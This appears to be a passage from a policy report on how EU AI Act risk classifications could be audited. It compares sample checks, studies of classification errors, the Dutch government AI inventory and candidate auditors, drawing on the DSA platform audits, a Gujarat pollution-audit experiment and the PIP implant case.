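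In 2021 the Commission estimated that each member state would need between 1 and 25 full-time staff to supervise the Act, depending on what it already had. Across 27 countries, that is between 27 and 675 people. Even the upper figure looks small for reviewing every exemption before release, unless exemptions turn out to be rare. The same staff would also have to handle complaints, incidents and the high-risk systems whose providers had classified them correctly.

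### How far sample checks could go

Supporters of checks after release can reply that authorities do not need to review every system. Suppose providers in one country have registered 2,000 exempt systems, and an official reviews 200 of them at random. If 40 of those exemptions are wrong, the authority can estimate that about 20% of all registered exemptions are wrong, with a margin of error of roughly 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. At one file a day, the review would take one official about a year. The precision depends mainly on the size of the sample, so a country with 20,000 registered systems could learn nearly as much from a sample of 200.

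The official could spend a second year checking the least plausible claims, and would probably find more errors that way. These targeted checks would protect more people per day of work, though they would not show how common errors are overall.

It is harder to deter providers than to measure their mistakes. If the authority checks a random tenth of the register every year, a system that stays on sale for five years has about a 41% chance of at least one check. Let *C* be the cost of meeting the high-risk requirements and *F* the fine for deliberately avoiding them. Suppose that a provider caught with a wrong label always has to pay *C*, and that the authority can prove intent in one case out of four. The provider's expected cost of using the wrong label is then:

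0.41 × (*C* + 0.25 × *F*)

A provider that accepts the high-risk level from the start pays *C*, the cost of compliance. The wrong label is therefore cheaper on average unless the fine is nearly six times *C*. A small company with an annual turnover of €5 million faces a maximum fine of 3% of turnover, or €150,000, for breaching most provider duties. That would deter it only if compliance cost less than about €26,000. A large company faces a much higher maximum, so the threat is more serious.

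These numbers are only illustrative, and they leave out customers who leave a provider after an official correction. The calculation is also based on a provider that weighs only gains and losses, while many companies simply want to obey the law. But the numbers show that authorities would deter more providers by checking more often or by getting better at proving intent. An authority could get better at proving intent fairly cheaply by comparing a provider's database entry with its sales brochures.

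Supporters of independent audits object, with good reason, that an authority can sample only the systems it knows about. The 2,000 systems in the example exclude any that providers kept off the register by denying that the list applied, as the insurer could with its CV formatter, so neither the sample nor the 20% estimate would cover them. The register could look better every year simply because providers with weak claims had stopped registering.

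Authorities have other ways to find such systems. They can follow up complaints, read advertisements for recruitment software, and ask large employers what they use. They could also choose organisations at random, rather than systems, and ask each one for a full list of its AI. The AI Act does not require organisations to keep such a list, so at many companies officials would have to help compile it. Doing this department by department is an auditor's work, and would require far more staff than checking files at a day each.

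## How often organisations get the risk level wrong

Nobody has measured how often organisations assign the wrong risk level under the AI Act. The 20% error rate in the example of 2,000 registered exemptions was an assumption. Existing studies measure related things, such as how often experts disagree or how few systems appear in a public register, and these figures are easily mistaken for error rates.

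An organisation can fail to classify a system correctly in three ways, and each needs a different remedy. The hypothetical insurer may be unsure how the rule applies to its CV formatter, because two careful lawyers could reach different answers. It may give a system the wrong label, such as by calling its applicant ranker minimal-risk. Or it may give a system no label, because the recruitment department subscribed to a screening service and never told the compliance officer. Clearer guidelines would reduce doubt, and an auditor who reads the insurer's files could find wrong labels, but someone has to search the organisation to find systems that were never labelled.

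### Doubt about the rule

The most quoted figure for the share of AI systems whose risk level is unclear is now only of historical interest. It comes from *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), for which appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, tried to classify 106 company systems. The initiative judged 19 to be high-risk, 44 low-risk and one possibly prohibited, and could not classify the other 42. The high-risk share was therefore between 18% and 58%. Nine of the ten human resources systems were clearly high-risk and 13 of the 14 marketing systems clearly low-risk, but seven of the ten in accounting and finance were unclear.

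Much of the doubt came from undefined terms. Software that predicts when a machine will break down is often not part of that machine, so appliedAI could not tell whether it was a "safety component". appliedAI was also unsure about software whose failure would do no harm because a backup would take over.

appliedAI was working from drafts of the Act, before lawmakers had settled the Article 6(3) exemption or the Commission had written any guidelines. The appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* still offers the results as a reference for companies, with a warning that the analysis did not consider the exemption. It adds that a lack of information about some systems contributed to the unclear results.

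The appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* applies the final Act to 628 German AI start-ups. Reviewers could not classify 69 of them, or 11%. The fall from 40% does not show that the law has become clearer, because the second study covers different companies and again ignores the exemption, where many of the hardest questions arise. The reviewers also worked from descriptions on company websites, so they lacked facts the companies would know, such as whether one motion-tracking product could identify the people it filmed.

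The appliedAI Institute could classify 559 of 628 start-ups, and it rated 142 of those 559 (25%) as high-risk. It contrasts this with the European Commission's 2021 estimate that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. But the Institute counted a start-up as high-risk if any one of its AI uses was, and the 628 start-ups together had 2,451 uses. If each of the 142 had only one high-risk use, about 6% of all uses would be high-risk, which is within the Commission's range.

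Companies also have doubts about how to classify their own systems. *Self-Service or Not?* describes a test in which 78 employees of a large industrial company classified AI systems with an online questionnaire. Researchers watched 11 of them. Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 had difficulty with particular questions, and nine mentioned the one about whether a product law required an outside assessment. Only half of the observed employees who answered a follow-up survey felt confident using the questionnaire without help.

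Some employees made mistakes without being in doubt. When asked about banned practices, several considered how somebody might misuse their system instead of what it was for, which often led them to choose the wrong level. An engineer who knew the term "safety component" from machinery law could apply that definition without noticing the difference. A company that asks for help only when its employees feel unsure would miss such errors. The researchers did not compare the 67 employees' answers with a correct set, so the test gives no error rate.

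The Act also lacks an official way to calculate risk. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* finds no such method in the Commission's publications from its 2021 impact assessment to its 2025 guidelines. According to the paper, providers who choose their own method could engage in "risk hacking", adjusting what they measure until the result supports a lower risk level.

Suppose the insurer's CV formatter deletes any mention of parental leave, and 2% of applicants mention it. The insurer could report that the fault affects 2% of all applicants, which sounds minor, or 100% of those who mention parental leave. Both figures are accurate, and the Act's definition of risk does not specify which group the probability should refer to.

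This gap probably affects fewer labels than the paper implies. Most classifications depend on whether a use is on the list or meets a condition for exemption, which can normally be checked without a calculation. The choice of method matters mainly in borderline cases, such as deciding whether the formatter materially influences who gets an interview.

### How often reviewers agree

If reviewers often disagree about the same systems, an auditor's disagreement with a provider is weak evidence that the provider made a mistake. But the percentage of systems on which reviewers agree makes them look more consistent than they are, because most systems are not high-risk and two reviewers who usually answer "not high-risk" will often agree by chance.

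Suppose two auditors independently review 100 systems. Each calls 20 of them high-risk, and they agree on 80.

| | Auditor B: high-risk | Auditor B: not high-risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor A: high-risk | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Auditor A: not high-risk | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

If they had labelled systems at random in these proportions, both would have said "high-risk" for 4% of systems (0.2 × 0.2) and "not high-risk" for 64% (0.8 × 0.8). They would have agreed on 68% by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

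kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. These auditors agree 80% of the time, but their kappa is closer to 0 than to 1. Auditor B disagrees with half of auditor A's high-risk ratings, so the choice of auditor could matter to an insurer with a doubtful system.

The most direct test of how experts judge risk levels is very small. Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026), in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, asked five AI ethics experts to judge two open-source systems. All five rated a CV-ranking tool high-risk. They disagreed about a tool that outlines organs and other structures in medical scans and also predicts body statistics. Three called it high-risk, one called it prohibited and one could not tell. Experts can therefore disagree about whether a product is legal.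 The researchers chose this tool because its risk level depends on a contestable fact, so the result does not show how often experts disagree about ordinary systems.

The same study suggests why documents alone may not be enough to determine a system's risk level. The researchers used software that looks for 44 facts relevant to the Act, such as a system's field of use and how autonomously it works. The documentation left 38 of these facts unknown for the CV tool and 39 for the scan tool. A commercial provider's files should contain more than an open-source project's public notes, but an auditor would still need to ask questions.

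*Risky Business or Safe Bets?* gives a much larger comparison, between language models and people. Five models released in 2024 and early 2025 classified each use by vote, and two human reviewers then corrected the results they thought wrong. The reviewers kept the models' risk level for 501 of the 559 start-ups (90%), which works out at a kappa of about 0.84. They lowered it for 57 of the other 58.

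That kappa is probably too high, because the reviewers saw the models' labels and reasons before deciding. The models missed none of the start-ups that the reviewers considered high-risk. The models may have been that thorough, or the reviewers may have accepted a plausible argument for "low-risk" without looking further. The appliedAI Institute says it did not use a stricter method because it wanted only an exploratory map.

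Other tests of language models use invented cases. In the *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), an AI system found 88% of the high-risk scenarios, and 82% of the scenarios it labelled high-risk were high-risk. It was worse at telling limited from minimal risk. Each scenario has an intended answer, whereas a real company's brochure may contradict its instructions.

Lawyers also disagree, at least on a related task. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), three legal experts assessed each excerpt of technical documentation for compliance with the Act. Their agreement was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that can handle more than two reviewers. *AIReg-Bench* describes this as moderate and too low for strong conclusions. Agreement on risk levels could well be higher, because judging compliance is probably harder. It involves questions such as whether a company has tested its system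 enough.

### The labels in the Dutch government's inventory

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) collected the best evidence on the risk levels organisations assign to their own AI systems. Its full Dutch report, *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), breaks down the 433 systems that 70 government organisations reported. Of these, 141 had ended, five had an unknown status, and 287 were in use or on trial. The organisations gave those 287 the following risk levels.

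| Level given by the organisation | Systems |
|---|---|
| Minimal | 155 |
| Limited | 60 |
| High | 30 |
| Unknown | 42 |

The organisations had assessed the risks of 132 of the 287 systems, or 46%. They had not assessed 81, and did not know whether they had assessed the other 74. Even among the systems they called high-risk, a third had no assessment. A label can still be right without one, since a speech-to-text tool for internal meetings, for example, is very likely minimal-risk even if nobody has assessed it. Nor does having an assessment show that the label is right, because most of the assessments concerned privacy, which an organisation can assess carefully without consulting the AI Act.

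Three organisations had systems for comparing fingerprints. One classed its system as minimal-risk, another as limited-risk and the third as high-risk. The Algemene Rekenkamer points out that the organisations may use the systems for different purposes, and the level depends on the purpose, so the different labels do not prove an error. Confirming that someone is the person on a passport is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, while identifying an unknown person may be. The "limited" label is harder to explain, because fingerprint matching does not obviously trigger any of the transparency duties.

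Some labels may be too high. One organisation gave the high-risk level to a system that detects and responds to digital security threats. Cybersecurity is not one of the eight areas on the Act's list, but critical infrastructure is, so an auditor would have to ask what the system protects. The label could be right if it protects something like a power grid.

The Court of Audit did not test whether organisations act on their incentive to choose a low level, but its figures allow a rough check. The incentive should be strongest for systems that an organisation built itself, because it then carries the provider's duties. Organisations rated 17 of their 115 in-house systems as high-risk, or 15%, compared with 13 of the other 172, or 8%. The incentive alone would produce the opposite pattern. In-house systems may do more sensitive work, such as selecting people for inspection, while bought ones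 may include more office software. The comparison therefore doesn't rule out that organisations rated their own systems too low, but it doesn't support that suspicion either.

The organisations reported all these figures themselves. The court, the Algemene Rekenkamer, did not check whether their labels were correct or their lists complete, and many of the labels were still provisional in 2024. One organisation considered its system minimal-risk, but it knew that others read the Act differently and planned to discuss it with them. The court later planned to examine how Customs and the police use algorithms as part of its audit for 2025. That could show how particular systems work, but it would not recheck the 287 labels.

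### Systems missing from the list

Of the 433 Dutch systems, 22 (5%) were in the public Algorithm Register. This share overstates the problem, because most of the 433 were experiments or had ended. But even if all 22 had been among the 120 systems in use, the register would have covered only 18% of those. The organisations were not necessarily breaking any rule, since they did not have to register every system and the deadlines for the more important ones had not yet passed.

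The register has since grown from 675 algorithms in January 2025 to 1,000 by September, according to a letter to parliament from the Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties (2025), the junior minister responsible for government digitalisation. Ministries had promised that by the end of 2025 they would add all the high-risk AI they used. The minister saw no need yet for a legal duty to register, but asked the government's internal auditors to test the quality and completeness of the entries. Growth alone does not show how complete the register is, because nobody knows how many algorithms it should contain. The register also includes algorithms that are not AI.

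A system that is missing from a public register may still be in the organisation's own inventory, where an auditor would find it. The court could count the 411 unregistered systems only because their organisations knew about them. The Dutch survey could not count systems that the organisations themselves had overlooked, which are a more serious problem for auditors.

Organisations probably use AI systems that the survey didn't count. They had bought 83 of the 287 current systems from outside suppliers, sometimes as part of a larger software package, and one organisation told the court that there was a real chance of acquiring AI this way without knowing it. Some organisations were unsure whether they were using a prohibited system. The survey also left out employees' individual use of AI, such as a civil servant asking ChatGPT on a personal account to summarise a file.

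It is hard to tell from outside how often organisations get the risk level wrong, as New York City's law on hiring algorithms shows. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked whether 391 employers had published the bias audits the law requires. Most had not, but someone looking at an employer's website cannot tell whether the employer broke the law, had no hiring algorithm or decided that its algorithm was not covered.

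The New York State Comptroller later audited the city's enforcement of the law and found many more possible violations than city officials had found among the same companies. This is good evidence that a second reviewer can find what the first one missed. But these were only possible violations, and the companies were not a random sample of the city's employers, so neither investigation shows what share of employers wrongly decided the law did not apply to them.

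### A study that would settle the question

Researchers could measure how often organisations wrongly declare their systems not high-risk by taking a random sample of systems with that label and having experts classify them again without seeing it. No study so far has combined a random sample, blind review and the final rules. Such a study would need the cooperation of many organisations, including some that expect the results to make them look bad.

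For each system, the researchers would collect the instructions, sales material and technical documents, and interview a few users. They would remove the provider's risk label and the reasons for it. Two experts would then classify the system independently, and a third would examine any disagreement. The researchers should include some systems that organisations had labelled high-risk. This would prevent the experts from guessing the original label and allow the researchers to find labels that were too high.

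The experts need an option for systems whose risk level is open to reasonable dispute, because otherwise the study would count genuine uncertainty as error. If both experts independently call the insurer's CV formatter high-risk and can point to the feature that makes it so, the insurer's label is probably wrong. If the experts disagree with each other, it is hard to fault the insurer for choosing one of their answers.

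A single review of each system would not be enough to measure the error rate, even if a very good expert did it. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 low-risk labels are wrong, and the expert judges any system correctly 95% of the time. The expert would catch about 48 of the 50 wrong labels, but would also wrongly object to about 48 of the 950 correct ones. Half of the objections would be mistakes, and a study that counted them all would report nearly double the true error rate.

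With a sample of 400 systems and a true error rate of 5%, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points either way. That is enough to distinguish a rare problem from a common one, but not to compare ten industries. Researchers could start before the high-risk rules apply in December 2027, using the risk levels that companies have already given their systems. They would have to repeat the study afterwards, because companies may classify more carefully, or more in their own favour, once a risk level has legal consequences.

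Finding systems missing from the inventory would take separate work. Researchers could choose some departments at random, compile their own list of systems from purchase records and interviews, and check how many were in the organisation's inventory. If they found 40 systems in the insurer's departments and only 30 were in its inventory, they would estimate that the inventory was about 75% complete for those departments. The true figure would probably be lower, because some systems would be on neither list.

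## Who could serve as auditors and how independent they would be

An auditor who searches an insurer's departments for forgotten AI systems and classifies each one needs legal knowledge, some technical skill and a right to see the company's records. Several kinds of organisation have some of these, but none has a record of auditing risk levels under the AI Act, so the best evidence comes from related work, such as audits of online platforms, medical devices and factory pollution.

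| Candidate | Skills | Access | Who pays | Main conflict of interest | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notified bodies and testing companies | Product safety, technical documents | Strong, but only within a conformity assessment | The provider | Want repeat business, and may sell the assessment that follows a high level | Long for products, with one notorious failure; very short for AI |
| Accounting firms | Checking records and controls across large organisations | By contract, or by law for large platforms | The audited company | Often sell the client other services | Yearly platform audits since 2024 |
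| Specialist AI audit firms | Testing AI systems | Usually by contract | The audited company | A single client may matter a great deal | Short |
| Non-profit evaluators | Testing the most advanced models | Whatever the developer allows | Mostly donors | Need the developer's goodwill | A few reviews of leading developers |
| Public audit offices and regulators | Law and public administration; AI skills vary | Legal powers | Mostly taxpayers | Political pressure, or a duty to promote the industry | Useful audits of government algorithms; little AI Act enforcement yet |
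| Academics and civil society | Research methods, knowledge of affected people | Public material, test queries, information requests | Grants and donations | Campaign aims, or reliance on company data | Exposed several well-known faults |

### Notified bodies and testing companies

Notified bodies already compare technical documents with the wording of EU laws. During a conformity assessment they also have a legal right to see a provider's tests and data, but only for the systems under assessment. To review the hypothetical insurer's whole inventory, a notified body would need a contract with the insurer or a new legal power. Its staff would probably be better at classifying a camera in the corridor than at deciding whether a shortened CV could stop someone from getting an interview.

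Article 31 of the Act requires a notified body to be independent of the provider it assesses, that provider's competitors, and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The body, its top managers and its assessors may not take a direct part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, although they may use an assessed system that they need for their own operations. They also may not do other work, particularly consultancy, that could compromise their judgement. The body must document how it protects its impartiality, keep providers' information confidential, and employ enough people who understand AI, data and the Act's requirements.

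Article 31 does not stop a provider from choosing and paying its notified body. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the Act for entrusting assessments to private companies that have contracts with the providers.

A notified body can also have a financial reason to set the level too high. If it decides that the insurer's camera performs remote identification, the insurer may have to buy a conformity assessment, which the same notified body could offer to sell. Lawmakers could prevent this by barring auditors from carrying out conformity assessments on any system whose level they have reviewed.

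### The supply of notified bodies

The first sign of a supply of auditors came in March, when the testing company DEKRA (2026) announced that it was the first body accredited for biometric systems under the AI Act. The accreditation, granted by the Dutch Accreditation Council, covers all three kinds of biometric system on the Act's list. The announcement overstates what accreditation does when it describes DEKRA as "authorized to conduct conformity assessment" of such systems.

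Accreditation is a national accreditation body's confirmation that an assessor is competent. According to Jacobs and colleagues, Europe's accreditation bodies prefer to test assessors for Annex VII work against EN ISO/IEC 17065, a standard for organisations that certify products and services. A public authority decides separately whether to designate an assessor as a notified body, and accreditation is the preferred way to prove competence to that authority. By becoming accredited, DEKRA had therefore done much of the preparation for designation, but accreditation alone did not allow it to issue certificates under the Act.

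The European Commission must publish a list of notified bodies and the work each may do, according to its *Article 35* page. There appears to be no reliable count of the bodies member states had designated under the AI Act by early December 2026. The number is probably very small, given the timetable that notified bodies expect.

Team-NB, the association of medical-device assessors, warned in October 2025 that a shortage of notified bodies could "massively hinder" the Act (Taylor, 2025, *Euro Roundup*). Team-NB later said that designation can start only after the EU and national governments have adopted implementing rules, perhaps in early 2027. That would leave less than two years before August 2028 for the bodies to be designated and to assess medical devices. Team-NB expects bottlenecks near the deadline, partly because assessments take more work without harmonised standards. Its members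 would benefit from an easier designation procedure, but their experience supports the warning.

The EU adopted its current medical device law in 2017. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) counts 18 designated bodies in 2020, 25 in 2021, 36 in 2022 and 42 in 2023. Manufacturers have less choice than those numbers suggest. By the end of 2025, two of the 41 bodies surveyed had each issued more than 1,000 certificates, while 33 had each issued fewer than 300.

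The Digital Omnibus allows bodies that want designation under both the AI Act and a product law, such as the law on medical devices, to submit a single application and undergo one assessment, but only if the product law also provides for this. One designation under the AI Act then covers every Section A product law for which the body is designated. Notified bodies that use the temporary permission to assess AI in products must apply for designation by 28 January 2028.

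This helps companies that test lifts and medical devices. But a member state still cannot designate anyone to assess recruitment or welfare software, so audits of risk levels in those areas would need a new kind of approval or auditors from another profession.

### Accounting firms and the platform audits

Accounting firms know how to examine a whole organisation. To check that a company's list of debts is complete, auditors may start from invoices and payments and look for each one on the list. They could use the same method to find AI systems missing from an inventory. The firms know less about discrimination, welfare or recruitment, and they often sell advice to the companies they audit.

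The closest precedent for these audits is the yearly audits of large online platforms under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). Among the social media platforms, EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn, as listed in the DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). The consultancy FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI, a specialist firm, audited Wikipedia.

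KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two years.

| Auditors' opinions | 2024 reports | 2025 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
| Individual duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Individual duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Individual duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

Auditors who were paid by the platforms still gave most of them a negative overall opinion, which is evidence that paid auditors don't always tell clients what they want to hear. In 2025 the platforms did worst on the duty to tell people promptly what happened to a complaint about content and how to challenge the decision, with 43% of reports negative on that duty. The fall in negative opinions on individual duties is harder to interpret, because the platforms may have improved or the auditors may have become more lenient.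 KPMG also sells audits in the market it is reporting on.

The auditors were much more cautious about duties that require judgement. Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as harm to public debate or fundamental rights. Albert reviewed all 19 first-year reports and found that most auditors limited themselves to procedure. They checked that a risk assessment existed and that the platform had linked each risk to a countermeasure.

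One of these duties is to assess the risks of an important new feature before launching it. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this, but did not say whether any feature already launched should have been assessed first. An auditor who took the same approach might advise the insurer to write a better classification policy without saying whether its CV formatter is high-risk.

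In the first year, auditors gave no opinion on the risk duties of four platforms because the Commission was investigating them, so the public got no independent opinion on the platforms under the most suspicion. EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO belong to an industry group that recommends withholding conclusions in many such cases, because the Commission may have evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that the firms also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

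X's auditor, FTI Consulting (2024), ignored this advice. It worked on the audit from March to August 2024 and was the only firm to give negative opinions on the risk duties. According to Albert, FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendations, moderation and advertising contributed to those risks. X said it had a separate assessment of data-related risks but could not produce it.

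X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the Commission's investigation and the uncertain meaning of the law. It then hired BDO for the next audit. BDO (2025) gave no conclusion on duties under investigation, and KPMG's comparison shows no negative opinion on any individual duty for X that year. (X's overall opinion was still negative because of the number of investigations.)

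This is one case, and only two of the 19 platforms changed auditors between the first two rounds. Changing auditors can also protect independence, and some EU audit rules require it after a number of years. The problem for audits of risk levels is that the insurer would choose the replacement. If its auditor called the CV formatter high-risk, the insurer could look for a firm known to be more cautious about giving that rating.

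Critics also point to weak and inconsistent methods. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares how auditors checked the labelling of influencers' advertising on eight platforms. The auditors interpreted the duty differently and tested compliance with different rigour, yet they found all eight platforms compliant. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) criticises EY's audits of Facebook and Instagram and KPMG's audit of TikTok for inconsistent methods and shallow technical examination of AI systems.

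The campaign group AlgorithmWatch objects that the large audit firms often lack expertise in human rights. Many of them already had business relationships with the platforms they audited, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments*.

The platform audits suggest that accounting firms could check the insurer's inventory for missing systems and catch obvious mistakes, such as a minimal-risk label on a system that ranks applicants. They are weaker evidence that the firms would give a clear opinion on a borderline system.

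### Specialist firms and non-profit evaluators

A specialist firm may understand AI better, but it is often small, so losing one client could hurt it more than it would hurt EY. Wikipedia's audits show that such a firm can still judge a client harshly. In the 2024 reports, Wikipedia was the only platform without a negative opinion on any duty, but in 2025 it had the highest share of negative opinions, according to KPMG. Albert's count of auditor changes implies that Holistic AI, a specialist firm, did both audits. One client, especially a non-profit, cannot show how specialist firms usually behave.

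Non-profit evaluators can work without charging a fee. METR, which tests the most advanced AI models, published a critical review in October 2026 of Anthropic's claim that the risk from its models was low. But a developer that dislikes such a review can refuse to cooperate with the next one, unless the law gives the evaluator a right of access. There are also few of these groups, and they specialise in measuring what powerful models can do. That skill would help an auditor decide whether a model poses systemic risk, but would be of little use in deciding whether a CV formatter performs a narrow task.

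### Public audit offices and regulators

Public audit offices have the best combination of access and independence for auditing government systems. They have a legal right to see official records, and the ministry under audit neither chooses nor pays them. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by government bodies and found that six did not meet its basic requirements. Public audit offices normally have no power over private insurers or software vendors.

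Regulators have power over private companies. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, as Stan (2026) describes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. But Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the Commission faces criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement.

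Hartmann and colleagues do not consider regulators genuinely independent when they audit software run by public administrations. A public audit office is a better choice than a regulator for auditing a benefits office's system, because its job is to criticise the government.

A regulator can also use private auditors without leaving the choice to the company. Under the UK's Online Safety Act, the regulator Ofcom can obtain a "skilled person's report" on an online service. According to the 2024 paper *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, either Ofcom hires the expert itself or the service hires one at Ofcom's request and with Ofcom's approval. If an EU authority had the same power, it could order a report on the insurer's inventory after a complaint and reject an auditor with close ties to the insurer.

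### Academics and civil society

University researchers, journalists and campaign groups usually have no client to please. But some have aims of their own, and a university laboratory may rely on a company for data or money, so their independence also needs checking. In Hartmann and colleagues' comparison of audit types, outside researchers mostly examine systems already in use, look for a particular harm, and do not need formal accreditation.

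They could not review the insurer's full inventory without a right to see it, but they could compare a tool's entry in the EU database with its advertising and file a complaint with an authority about any contradiction. This would save the authority much of the searching.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from a pollution experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). The state required many polluting factories to have a yearly audit by an outside firm, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

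Working with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers divided 473 factories at random into two groups. The 240 factories in the control group went on hiring their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers changed the arrangement over two years:

1. They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
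3. Independent technical staff repeated a random share of the auditor's measurements soon afterwards. These repeat visits are known as back-checks.
4. In the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on how closely the reported readings matched the back-checks.

The researchers also took independent measurements at control factories to test how honest the usual audits were. Auditors there reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while the independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit.

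Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. This held when the researchers compared reports by the same audit firms in both groups, so the improvement was not simply due to better firms joining the new scheme. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much pollution varies between factories). Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had most to fear from the regulator once it received accurate reports.

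The researchers introduced the changes together, so nobody can tell exactly how much of the effect came from random assignment, central payment or back-checks. Copying only central payment might achieve much less.

### The PIP breast implants

Even an auditor with no wish to please the client can miss a fraud by examining only what the client presents. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants around the world and secretly filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved PIP's quality system and monitored it. (It is not part of the TÜV group that employs two of the Weizenbaum authors.)

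TÜV Rheinland made eight announced visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008. It did not inspect PIP's business records or have the implants tested. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that it was using the wrong silicone.

In February 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* that, under the medical device law of the time, a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court left compensation to national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim, while French appeal courts found TÜV Rheinland liable to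 other patients in 2021.

The newer medical device law requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. Annex VII of the AI Act requires periodic audits but does not require any of them to be unannounced.

Surprise visits would matter less for most software than they did for silicone, but an auditor of AI risk levels could also fail to examine business records. An auditor who reads only the insurer's inventory and classification files will see what the compliance officer chose to include. Invoices may show that the recruitment department pays for a screening service that is not on the list. A rule for audits of risk levels should therefore name the records an auditor must check, because the PIP ruling shows that courts might not infer a duty to check them from a general duty.

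### Three scales of independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander use three scales, each running from 0 to 3. Their "principal" scale grades who controls and pays the auditor. For example, a firm that the insurer hires gets a 2.

The "substrate" scale grades how separate the auditor's technology is from the audited organisation's. An auditor who uses the same AI model, instructions and tools as the organisation gets a 0. One who uses a different version of the model but shares tools gets a 1, and one who uses a different model family and tools from another supplier gets a 2. To get a 3, the auditor must share no trained component with the organisation, and others must be able to reproduce the important checks without the organisation's help. If either side refuses to disclose its technology, the grade cannot be higher than 1.

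This could matter for risk levels because language models can already sort large inventories. Suppose the insurer's compliance team uses a model that overlooks 10% of high-risk systems, and the auditor uses one that is just as accurate. If *p* is the share each overlooks and *ρ* is the correlation between their mistakes, the share that both overlook is:

*p*² + *ρ* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If the insurer and the auditor each overlook 10% of high-risk systems and their mistakes are unrelated, both will overlook the same system 1% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, that figure is 10% and the audit adds nothing. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a test in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. At that correlation, the insurer and the auditor would both overlook about 5% of high-risk systems. Using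 a different supplier therefore helps, but less than it would if the mistakes were unrelated.

The "evidence" scale grades records by who could have falsified them. A system's own account of what it did gets a 0, and logs that its provider controls get a 1. Grade 2 requires records that outsiders have witnessed, so that later changes would show. Grade 3 requires technical proof that the provider did not invent the records. In an audit of a risk level, the insurer's summary of a tool's purpose would be grade 0 and the insurer's internal files grade 1. A dated brochure that customers have kept comes close to grade 2, since the insurer cannot change their copies.

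The table applies the scales to two ways of auditing the insurer.

| Scale | Accounting firm hired by the insurer | Inspectors from a public authority |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | 2 | 3 |
| Substrate | 0, if it sorts the inventory with the insurer's own AI model | 3, if people classify each system themselves |
| Evidence | 0, if it relies on the insurer's summaries | 1, if they read the insurer's internal files |
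| Overall (the lowest grade) | 0 | 1 |

The accounting firm could raise its overall grade to 2 by having people make the important decisions and by collecting brochures from customers. This would put it above the inspectors, despite their legal powers, unless they also collected better evidence.

Notified bodies are harder to place on the principal scale. Ghanem and Al-Bander give them a 3, but under their definition an outside organisation paid by the company it audits gets a 2, and most notified bodies would fit that description.

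Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how many faults different audits of an AI agent would reveal. In their model, an outside firm that uses the agent's own model family finds and reports 8.9% of the hardest faults, compared with 51.6% for an internal team with different technology and better evidence. They conclude that improving the evidence and the technology should come before changing who controls the auditor.

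The Gujarat results give a reason to doubt that order. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that an outside firm paid by the client reports 90% of the faults it finds. In Gujarat's control group, auditors reported at most about 12% of the factories that exceeded the particle limit (7% out of 59%). Some auditors may not have measured properly, so the 12% is not strictly comparable with the 90%. But if an auditor paid by the client reported only 12% of the faults it found, even Ghanem and Al-Bander's best-equipped outside firm would reveal about 10% of the hardest faults instead of 77%, and who pays the auditor could matter as much as the technology.

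### Which designs the evidence favours

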